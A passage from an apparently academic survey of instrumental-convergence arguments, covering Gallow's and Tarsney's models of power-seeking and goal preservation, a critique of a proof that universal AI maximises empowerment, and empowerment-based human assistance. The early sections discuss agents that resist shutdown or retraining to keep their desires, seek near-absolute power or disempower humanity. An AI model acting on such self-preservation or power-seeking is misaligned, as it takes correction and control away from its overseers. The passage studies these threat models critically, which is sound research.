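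Suppose Sia has ten plans, of which two go straight to work and eight begin by building a machine. If every plan has a certain result and her desires are sampled from a normal distribution, she builds the machine 80% of the time. If each machine plan instead ends in a lottery among four worlds that no other plan can lead to, the figure falls to about 57%. As the lotteries become more unpredictable, it approaches 25%, because Sia then builds the machine only if she finds both direct plans worse than average.

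Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If agents like Sia care only about the prizes, the half who prefer *b* do better by keeping their desires, and the other half are indifferent. If the indifferent agents toss a coin, 75% of all agents keep their desires. If Sia may also care about whether her desires change, two of the three possible outcomes require keeping them. With the outcomes' values drawn independently from one distribution, she keeps her desires 67% of the time.

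In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that when an agent abandons a goal, it does not fail to take a means required by any goal it has. Gallow's model treats a change of goals as an act, which Sia judges by the desires she has beforehand. That seems right for an agent deciding whether to let someone retrain it, but less clearly right for one whose goals drift without any decision.

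### From a bias to a catastrophe

A preference for having more choices later differs from a preference for staying alive, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can end the game safely or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most two rounds, there are three plans, two of which begin with pulling the trigger. If the plans were equally likely to be chosen, 67% of agents would pull it. Under normal sampling the figure is about 64%, because pulling the trigger leaves more to chance.

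The example depends on a safe option that closes off every later choice, whereas staying alive usually keeps choices open. But it does show that we can't infer anything about survival without looking at the particular decision.

Gallow applies the same caution to the extermination of humanity. A reader of the draft suggested that a world without other agents would be more predictable, so a bias towards predictable acts would favour getting rid of them. Gallow answers that the whole history has to be predictable, including the attempt, and it is hard to predict how people would respond to an attack. It is also unclear whether Sia would face more choices in a world without people, since other agents tend to force her to make decisions. Sia's wish to keep her desires might lead her to resist being shut down by people who want to change them, but people might also help her satisfy those desires.

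Gallow adds that an option can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few pick either. This is a good reply to anyone who treats extermination as a single act among many possible ones. It is weaker against a claim about first steps, because 90% of agents wait for the second prize. His stronger argument is that nobody has shown that the steps that open up more choices are the ones that harm people.

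### Power as a wider range of lotteries

Tarsney agrees that earlier work had not established a general link between random goals and power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he tries to establish one. He represents a sequence of decisions as a finite tree whose branches each end in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which gives a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power in a situation when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries from there.

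Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about the distribution from which the agent's goal is drawn. Swapping the scores that a utility function gives to any outcomes must not change its probability, every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability, and it must be almost certain that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. The scores need not be independent or follow any particular curve. A goal counts as convergent only if the result holds for every distribution that meets these conditions.

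"Wider" can mean several things, and how strongly agents converge depends on which one we choose:

| The wider range... | Chance that an agent chooses it over the narrower one |
|---|---|
| includes every lottery in the narrower range, and others | More than 50% |
| surrounds the narrower range, with room to move in every direction | 100% |
| includes the narrower range once someone relabels the outcomes | At least 50% |
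| surrounds the narrower range once someone relabels the outcomes | More than 50% |

Sia's choice whether to keep or change her desires, in the version where she cares only about the prizes, is an example of the first row. Keeping her desires leaves both prizes available, while changing them leaves only one, and 75% of agents keep their desires.

In an example of the second row, a machine produces one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3. A lever lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which lowers the other two to 1/4 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes wants the lever, because the lever lets it shift probability towards whatever it likes best.

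Relabelling allows a comparison between ranges that concern different outcomes, such as control over the weather and control over the trains. It also weakens the result, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. The first gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged. The second gives them 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down therefore gives more power in the sense of the third row. But only agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 would choose the second lottery, and they would have gone down without it, so half of all agents still go up.

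Gallow warned that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that this concerns power relative to an agent's particular ends, whereas the range of lotteries available to an agent does not depend on its ends. He admits that the first two results are elementary but thinks they are informative, partly because they imply that agents will give something up to gain power. Suppose an agent values the machine's three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. Its expected value is 0.5 without the lever and 0.625 with it, so in exchange for the lever it would accept a risk of up to 20% of being given the worst outcome outright.

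Tarsney also uses the results to support more familiar items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one available lottery, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival widens its range. Free information never narrows the range, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy or computing power might widen it in every direction, though Tarsney concedes that this requires a good deal of idealisation. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so the conditions in the first two rows rarely hold exactly.

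### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no measure that ranks every pair of situations can be convergent in his sense, though such a measure would be more useful. His proof compares two kinds of control over a lottery. In a lottery with ten outcomes, an agent with a *veto* can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. An agent with a *boost* can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the others.

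| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if one outcome scores 0 and the rest score 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Expected utility if one outcome scores 1 and the rest score 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Empowerment | 0.152 bits | 0.133 bits |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, to protect itself against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the boost. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions that consist almost entirely of either kind of agent, so someone who knows only that the conditions hold cannot say which option an agent is more likely to choose.

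A more specific distribution can determine which option most agents choose. If the ten scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, about 89% of agents choose the boost, although empowerment ranks the veto higher. Empowerment assigns a number to every situation, so it ranks all of them, and Tarsney's theorem implies that it therefore cannot be a convergent goal in his sense. The same is true of POWER with a fixed reward prior. Either measure could still predict behaviour well for a particular population of agents, but choosing between the measures would require knowing something about those agents' goals.

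### Near-total power

The difficulty of ranking options disappears when one option is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has every lottery in its range, so no agent that maximises expected utility can do better by its own lights. Nobody will ever have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the range of lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents that have a good chance of getting near-absolute power than about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for it and seeking power carries large risks.

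How tempting absolute power is depends on how well the agent expects to do without seeking it. Suppose a successful attempt to gain it leads to the agent's best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt leads to its worst, worth 0. An agent that expects 0.5 without trying will make the attempt if its chance of success is above 50%. An agent that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%.

Thorstad, whose 2026 paper draws on Gallow, points out that many agents might pursue power without pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He doubts that general facts about rationality show that power-seeking agents would go that far, and takes Gallow to have shown that this conclusion needs substantive assumptions about what the agents want. Tarsney's argument about absolute power helps support the conclusion, because it implies that more power never becomes unwelcome to the agents in his model.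 But Thorstad observes that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing in itself, and Tarsney's main results leave out preferences of that kind.

One agent's power also need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, and who are so deferential that any of them could get a different combination by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who doubt that alignment will succeed, list two separate challenges in a reply to critics: that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals, and that convergence suggests they will seek power and self-preservation. The pizza example shows why someone who fears disempowerment needs to argue that goals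 will conflict as well as that AI systems will seek power.

### Where the two models differ

Gallow and Tarsney disagree more about what an outcome includes than about the mathematics. In Gallow's grand worlds, an outcome includes how the agent reached it. A lottery available after one act is therefore never available after another, so the first two rows of Tarsney's table, which contain the only guarantee of 100%, cannot apply. Tarsney accepts that no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power. He suggests that, from a position of ignorance, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The weaker forms of convergence may therefore still hold, but he leaves the question open.

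The difference matters less when an agent has many options. Suppose death leads to one future, while a living agent can choose among ten, including the one it gets by doing nothing. If doing nothing and being dead count as the same outcome, 95% of agents choose to live, assuming indifferent agents toss a coin. If they count as different outcomes, there are eleven futures, and 91% choose to live. Gallow could accept both figures, but he doubts whether the decisions that a real superintelligence faces will resemble this one or the game of roulette.

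Neither model accounts for similarity between outcomes. Readers of Gallow's draft objected that an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly, which contradicts his assumption of independence. Tarsney drops independence, but his symmetry condition still rules out treating some outcomes as more alike than others. Suppose the last nine of the ten prizes are tins of paint in barely distinguishable shades. If agents value the tins almost equally, they are in effect choosing between the first prize and paint, and the share of agents that wait falls from 90% towards 50%. Thorstad's Dreamland, with its many ways of counting sheep, raises the same problem for Turner's theorems.

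In both models, an agent's behaviour as a whole depends on its goals. Tarsney's ranges of lotteries are a goal-independent measure, but they cannot rank the veto and the boost. Every agent with a preference wants the lever, and this is the closest either model comes to goal-independent behaviour. But agents with different favourites use the lever to make different outcomes more likely.

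## Hayashi and Takahashi's proof about universal AI

Gallow and Tarsney ask what an agent is likely to do when nobody knows its goal. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Hayashi and Takahashi study an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward it receives, and conclude that it also maximises empowerment. They add that it seeks power both for its own sake and for the reward that power brings. Their conclusion, as worded, comes closer to a convergence theorem than anything discussed so far. A LessWrong summary with the same title goes further, saying that such agents "unavoidably" seek power.

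Hayashi and Takahashi posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in March. The forum summary drew one short, approving comment that didn't question the mathematics. But the paper's conclusion does not follow, as a counterexample of a world with two buttons shows.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

The ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined mathematically in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). No computer could run it exactly. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with simpler programs. At every step it acts, receives an observation and a reward, and shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them best. It chooses each action by working through every possible future in every environment and finding the action with the highest expected reward. In *Open Problems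 in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. AIXI's definition does not mention empowerment, and the reward can be for anything.

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced the exhaustive planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, also keeps a collection of hypotheses about its own policy, weighted by how well each has predicted its past actions. Write ζ for the weighted average of these policies and ξ for the weighted average of the environments. Given the history *h* so far, Self-AIXI chooses

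$$
\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)
$$

where *Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. A chess player could do something similar. Instead of calculating every line to the end, the player asks how the game would go after each possible move if they then carried on playing as they usually do. Each choice improves a little on the player's habits, and the improved habits then inform the next prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI.

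### The derivation

Computing empowerment exactly is impractical when there are many action sequences. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an approximation that scales better. Imagine an observer who sees the outcome *s* of an agent's actions and has to guess which sequence *z* the agent used. Let *p*(*z*) be how often the agent uses each sequence and *q*(*z*|*s*) the probability the observer gives it after seeing the outcome. Then

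$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(z\mid s)}{p(z)}\right] = I(z;s) - \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,q(z\mid s)\big)\right]
$$

Here *I* is the mutual information between actions and outcome, and *p*(*z*|*s*) is the *posterior*, the correct answer to the observer's question. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the correct answer. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The left-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and its maximum is called variational empowerment.

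There are two ways to raise the bound. One is to train the observer to guess better, which brings the bound closer to the mutual information. The other is to change the agent's behaviour so that different action sequences have more distinguishable outcomes, which raises the mutual information itself. The first improves the measurement. For example, *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) uses a tighter bound than earlier research, but this does not by itself give an agent more control.

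Hayashi and Takahashi take their version of the formula from Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They put the optimal policy π* in the place of the correct answer and Self-AIXI's self-model ζ in the place of the guess. Over *k* steps, this gives

$$
\text{variational empowerment} = I(z;s) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\right]
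$$

They argue that as Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π*, so the divergence falls to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. Since Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI, they conclude that AIXI "also emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment".

They also connect this to active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which agents act to minimise a quantity called free energy. One term in their expression for free energy is the negative of variational empowerment, so minimising that term over the guess *q* maximises variational empowerment. The connection adds no independent support, because it rests on the same equation with the sign reversed.

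### Two buttons

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons at every step. The left button lights a green lamp and the right button lights a red one. Green earns a reward of 1 and red earns nothing, so the optimal policy always presses left. As the agent learns, ζ gives a higher and higher probability to pressing left:

| Probability of "left" under ζ | Divergence from the optimal policy | Information under the optimal policy | Variational empowerment | Channel capacity |
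|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 bits | −1.00 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0 bits | −0.15 bits | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 0 bits | −0.01 bits | 1 bit |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Under the optimal policy the lamp is always green, so an observer who sees it learns nothing new about what the agent did. The mutual information is therefore zero throughout. Learning raises variational empowerment from −1 bit to its maximum of zero. The channel capacity, which is empowerment proper, stays at 1 bit because the agent could press either button. Learning has made ζ a better predictor and has changed nothing else in the formula.

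If the agent pressed the buttons with the probabilities in the left-hand column, the information it transmitted, and so its effective empowerment, would fall from 1 bit to 0.47, 0.08 and finally 0 as it learned to pursue its goal better.

The argument also doesn't cover which states the agent goes to. If an agent most prefers the closed room next to the hall with nine exits, it goes in and stays there, and its empowerment is then zero. ζ soon predicts this behaviour perfectly and the divergence vanishes, so by Hayashi and Takahashi's reasoning the agent has maximised its empowerment.

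The confusion arises partly because the derivation drops a maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi's definition of empowerment, like Klyubin and colleagues', takes the maximum over all the ways an agent might distribute its actions. Once they set that distribution equal to the optimal policy, there is nothing left to maximise over. Yet they call the last term "mutual information" in one line and "empowerment" two lines later. In the two-button example, the mutual information is 0 bits and the empowerment is 1 bit.

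The proof still fails if the maximum is restored. The distribution that achieves the channel capacity gives each button probability 1/2. If ζ has learned always to press left, it gives the right button probability zero, so its divergence from that distribution is infinite.

AIXI always takes the best action, but Hayashi and Takahashi sometimes represent it by a softmax rule, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability. If the two buttons are worth 1 and 0, this rule presses left 73% of the time and transmits 0.84 bits, but only because it sometimes presses the wrong button. If the left button were worth 5, the rule would press it 99.3% of the time and transmit only 0.06 bits, so the information shrinks as the choice matters more.

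### Influence in the wrong direction

So far I have assumed that the last term of the formula really is the mutual information between actions and outcomes. It isn't, because of what Hayashi and Takahashi use as the posterior. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it is

$$
p(z\mid h_{k+1}) = \pi^*(a_1\mid h_1)\times\pi^*(a_2\mid h_2)\times\cdots\times\pi^*(a_k\mid h_k)
$$

where $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the actions in the sequence *z*, $h_1$ is the history before the first of them, and $h_{k+1}$ is the history after the last. The right-hand side multiplies together the probability of each action given what the agent had seen *before* taking it. A posterior should give the probability of the actions in light of what happened *afterwards*.

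Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the same product correctly. They write the probability of a history as the product of the action probabilities times the product of the probabilities of the environment's responses. A posterior depends on both products. To infer from a green lamp that the agent pressed left, the observer has to know which button lights the green lamp, and the agent's policy does not contain that information.

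If the agent tosses a coin to choose a button, an observer who sees the lamp knows which button was pressed, so the lamp carries 1 bit. But Hayashi and Takahashi's product is still 1/2, the button's probability before the lamp came on, so their formula gives 0 bits. Over a single step, the product always equals the action's prior probability, so the formula gives zero for every policy in every world.

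Over several steps it can be positive, but it then measures something other than the agent's influence on the world. Suppose a lamp lights up green or red at random, and the agent presses left for green and right for red. This time neither button does anything. Substituting the product into the formula still gives 1 bit, because the lamp determines which button the agent presses.

Abel and colleagues have a name for the influence of observations on actions. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), they call it *plasticity*, and they prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi's substitution thus replaces the agent's influence on the world with the world's influence on the agent. Abel and colleagues' definition of empowerment, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) restates, also avoids the problem of the missing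 maximum. It is

$$
\mathfrak{E}(\Lambda,e) = \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} I(A\to O)
$$

where Λ is a set of possible agents, *e* is the environment, and the arrow means that only influence running from actions to later observations counts. If Λ contains just one agent, the formula gives what that agent does and not what it could do.

Hayashi and Takahashi's notation causes another difficulty because they define a history as including the agent's actions, so anyone who has the history can read off what the agent did. Taken literally, their definition would give two buttons 1 bit of empowerment even if neither did anything, and every situation with the same number of available actions would have the same empowerment. Elsewhere they describe the outcome as "the resulting state", and I have used that reading here because it makes their claim worth testing.

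### What learning converges to

The claim that the divergence falls to zero also needs more than Catt and colleagues proved. They show that ζ learns to predict Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the reward from this policy approaches the optimum. Neither result implies that ζ approaches any particular optimal policy. Suppose both lamps earn a reward of 1. One optimal policy always presses left, while Self-AIXI might always press right and do equally well. As ζ learned this, it would give the left button less and less probability, and its divergence from the left-pressing policy would grow without limit. (This problem does not arise if one action is always clearly best.)

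Hayashi and Takahashi describe the divergence as an existing term in Self-AIXI, but it does not appear in Catt and colleagues' definition. Their appendix proposes adding it, so that the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$
Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}
$$

Hayashi and Takahashi require λ to be positive in one place and negative in another. In the earlier case where only green earns a reward, if ζ gives each button a probability of 50%, the logarithm is 1 bit for the left button and minus infinity for the right. With a positive λ, the agent presses the right button, however bad it is. With a negative λ, it presses the left, but to apply the rule it must already know the optimal policy, which it is supposed to be learning. They say that the extra term makes no difference between actions when the optimal policy is deterministic, but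 here it makes an infinite difference. If λ is zero, the agent is the original Self-AIXI, which has no such term to reinterpret as empowerment.

Only the match in performance between Self-AIXI and AIXI remains, and even that result needed further work. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that it depends on Self-AIXI's policy being one of the policies the agent considers. Catt and colleagues did not give an example of a collection of policies that meets this condition. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues gave one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

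A second assumption has proved harder to justify. Catt and colleagues assume that an unusual action would not leave the agent much further from optimal performance than the action it actually takes. With γ at 0.9, the assumption allows the expected shortfall to be at most about 11% larger. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives an example where the assumption can fail. An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim. Self-AIXI has to predict what it would do once in the water, and if it assigns enough probability to letting itself sink, it stays on the shore and never learns whether it would have swum. Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem but has since marked it as broken.

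Kim and Lee avoid this assumption by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time, so that it keeps learning about choices it would otherwise avoid. They prove that it then becomes nearly optimal in the long run, though its policy must still be among those it considers. This is an advance for Self-AIXI, but the result concerns reward and does not cover empowerment.

### Power for its own sake

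The agents' match with AIXI counts against the claim that they seek power for its own sake. An agent that eventually earns as much reward as AIXI cannot keep giving up reward for power. If it gives up some reward to gain power, that power must bring in enough reward to make up the loss, which makes the motive instrumental, as in Turner's work. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest that designers could reduce the weight on an empowerment term over time so that reward comes to dominate. But the intrinsic motive would then fade as the agent approached AIXI's performance.

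Their distinction between the two motives is still useful. They illustrate it with an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both offer the same short-term reward. They write that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, whereas one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. But they attribute this preference to the region's "greater potential for discovering valuable future strategies". A patient reward maximiser would want those strategies too, so the example does not separate the motives.

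A better test would make the extra options worthless. Suppose two rooms each give a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays. One room is empty, and the other has two buttons that only change the colour of a lamp. Entering the room with the buttons carries a penalty of 0.01. If AIXI knows all this, it chooses the empty room. Now add a permanent bonus to the reward of 0.001 per step for each bit of empowerment. With γ at 0.99, the bonus for the room with the buttons is worth about 0.1 in total, so the agent enters it despite the penalty. It seeks control for its own sake because its designers rewarded it for having control.

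Hayashi and Takahashi also treat empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same thing, but the two can occur separately. An astronomer can learn a lot about distant stars without being able to affect them, while someone with two familiar light switches can control the lights but has nothing left to learn about them. An agent that seeks knowledge will often want control as well, since experiments require it. The forum summary describes an AI scientist that wants only to discover the truth and so tries to get more equipment and computing power. That worry is plausible, but the motive is again instrumental because the AI's final goal is knowledge, and Omohundro's argument about resources already covers it.

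## Myers and colleagues' theorem on helping people with unknown goals

Hayashi and Takahashi tried to derive empowerment from reward. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) argue in the opposite direction, that raising a person's empowerment also raises the reward the person gets, even if the assistant never learns what the person wants. This is a version of the proxy claim in which one agent does the empowering and another has the goal.

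In their setting, a robot and a person act in the same environment. The robot sees the person's actions but does not try to infer a goal from them, because acting on a slightly wrong guess can do harm. Its only aim is to raise the person's effective empowerment:

$$
\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t; s_+ \mid s_t)\right]
$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ is the person's action and $s_+$ is the state at a random future moment, which tends to be further away when γ is higher. If boxes trap the person, the robot can raise this quantity by moving the boxes, because the person's moves then lead to different places.

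To estimate this quantity, the robot learns to predict the future in two ways, with and without the person's current action. It learns both by matching each moment to the future that followed it, in batches that also contain futures from other moments. The difference between the two predictions measures how much the person's action mattered, and the robot receives that difference as its reward.

### The inequality

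Let *J* be the person's total discounted reward, averaged over all the goals they might have. The theorem says that for γ close enough to 1,

$$
\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J
$$

where *e* is about 2.718, β measures how reliably the person picks good actions, and the unit of information is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. Turned round, the inequality says that *J* is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. With β at 10, an empowerment of 1 nat would guarantee an average reward of 0.27, and 4 nats would guarantee 0.54, on a scale where nobody can get more than 1.

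The theorem assumes that a goal divides a fixed amount of reward among the states, and that every division is equally likely. With three states, for example, the shares might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. (The set of all such divisions is called a simplex.) The theorem also assumes that the person can reach every state, and that they know how the robot behaves and allow for it. Finally, it assumes that they are noisily rational, which means they choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where *Q* is the total reward they can expect after it.

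If the inequality holds, a highly empowered person must get some reward on average, but a person who gets a lot of reward may have hardly any effective empowerment, as with someone who is happiest at home and never goes out. The theorem therefore does not support the convergence claim.

The theorem also concerns an average over goals, which can be high even if some people lose the option they would have liked best. An assistant that steers everyone into the hall with nine exits helps most people, but the one in eleven who would have preferred the closed room lose it for good. The average also treats all states alike, as does a different bound that Ji and colleagues later proved for normally distributed rewards.

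### Inside the proof

The proof assumes that a person can always get back to where they were. No single action then has a lasting effect, and where the person will be in the distant future depends on their habits, which depend on their goal. Today's action is evidence about that future only because it is evidence about the goal. For example, if you see someone buy hiking boots, you can guess something about where they will spend next summer, because the purchase suggests what they want to do, even though it doesn't determine where they go. So an action can't carry more information about the distant future than it carries about the goal.

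Next, Myers and colleagues put an upper bound on how much an action can reveal about the goal. A noisily rational person whose options are worth between 0 and 1 always behaves somewhat randomly, and they show that such a person's actions can reveal at most (β/*e*)² nats. Finally, they tighten this bound to (β*J*/*e*)² and take square roots to get the theorem.

The final step does not follow. The limit of (β/*e*)² depends on the gap between the best and worst options, and one can't simply replace that gap with the person's average reward. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and for each goal one button earns 1 and the other earns 0. With β at 1, they press the right button 73% of the time, which reveals 0.111 nats about the goal. That is below the original limit of 0.135 but above the tightened one of 0.072. (This step of the proof makes no use of how goals are distributed,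 so two goals are enough to test it.)

The theorem fails if some choices are permanent. For example, a person might face two doors, each leading to a room that nobody can leave. They can reach every state from where they start, so the reachability assumption, as written, holds. Their first action determines everything that follows, so it carries ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information about the future. The left-hand side of the inequality is the square root of that, 0.83, but with β at 1 the right-hand side cannot exceed 0.37.

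A different problem arises if the person can always go back. Suppose they can move freely between two rooms. A lifetime of reward adds up to at most 1, so with γ at 0.99 a single step in the wrong room loses them at most about 0.01. Even with β at 10 and all the reward in one room, they choose that room only 52% of the time. With γ at 0.999, they choose it 50.2% of the time. As γ approaches 1, their choices become random whatever their goal, their effective empowerment falls to zero, and their average reward becomes the same whatever the robot does. The inequality holds only because its left-hand side goes to zero. Myers and colleagues also describe the rewards as averaging zero. On that scale, choosing at random earns nothing, and the inequality fails here too because the right-hand side shrinks to zero faster than the left. Letting β grow with the horizon would keep the person purposeful,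 but the guaranteed reward, $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, would then shrink towards zero.

I would not put much weight on the theorem, then, even as support for the proxy claim on average. The idea behind it is still reasonable, since a person whose actions make no difference can't steer towards anything. But a person can make a difference without getting what they want, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with an interface that delivers the person's intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. With two equally likely goals, the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about which one the person was pursuing. If someone swaps the controls and the person carries on as before, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Myers and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the person knows how the robot behaves and adapts to it, though real users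 may take a while to notice a change.

The noise in the person's behaviour can also mislead the robot. Suppose it faces the choice that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues gave their assistant, between working controls and a board of useless switches. A person who ignored the switches would have no effective empowerment with the board, so the robot would rightly choose the working controls. But a noisily rational person who can't reach any goal has no reason to prefer one action to another. They press things at random, which generates roughly 8 bits of influence over three steps, whereas the working controls allow at most 3.70. The robot would choose the board. (The theorem's assumption about rewards excludes this case, because it spreads goals over every state, including every pattern of switches.)

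### From trapped walkers to kitchens

The idea of training an assistant this way predates the theorem. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added an estimate of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. In their simplest test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid, and the assistant could move them. They compared this assistant with others that tried to infer the person's goal, over 100 trials with random goals.

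When blocks surrounded the person in the centre, an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, succeeded every time, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% if the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% if every cell was a candidate. The inferring assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowering assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps. Goal inference was therefore better than empowerment only when the list of goals was short and included the true one.

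Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on the lunar-landing game that came up in the discussion of Cannell's essay. Computing empowerment was too slow, so they used a stand-in, the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random simulations. The co-pilot knew whether a landing had succeeded but could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the co-pilot was trained with an empowerment bonus and 17% of the time when it was trained without one. The improvement depended on giving the bonus a small weight and on a separate reward for landing at the right place.

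Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in larger environments, so they repeated the grid test with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, their robot ended up doing about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did clearly better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. A version of their robot that maximised only the person's empowerment at the present step did far worse than one with a discount rate of 0.9, which also counted future empowerment.

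Their other test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "person" was a program trained to imitate human players. Myers and colleagues report these average rewards in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Empowering robot | Reward inference | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
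| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The robot beat every alternative in all three kitchens. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it learned to wait until the person put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. But the alternatives were weak, since neither of the other trained assistants did appreciably better than random moves in any kitchen. The empowering robot beat random moves by between 21% and 40%. Overcooked also has only one goal, serving dishes, so the results show that empowerment suits that goal but don't show that it helps across a wide range of goals.

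No real people took part in these experiments. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, later tested the idea with programmers. They trained a language model to complete code only up to the point where the next piece became hard to predict, so it would fill in the routine parts and leave the decisions to the person. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

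This is good evidence for that way of suggesting code, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a general aim. The training rule measures how predictable the text is, and Ellis and colleagues connect it to empowerment only under further assumptions. Someone who had never heard of empowerment might well have designed an assistant that stops when it is unsure what comes next.

### Whose power goes up

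Myers and colleagues give an example against their own objective. A couple who have a child have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, "yet we do not want assistive agents to stymie families from having children." Whether the couple's effective empowerment falls overall depends on which outcomes the designers count and how far ahead they look. Parents may gain influence over other things, and effective empowerment concerns what people actually do, not every option they might have. But a couple may want the child even if their empowerment falls. Committing to something usually means giving up alternatives, and the theorem gives no guarantee to people whose particular goal requires this.

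The objective also covers only the people whom the designers include. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* there is one person, but most real assistants work around others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in random five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach a goal. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less, with 100 layouts for each kind of assistant:

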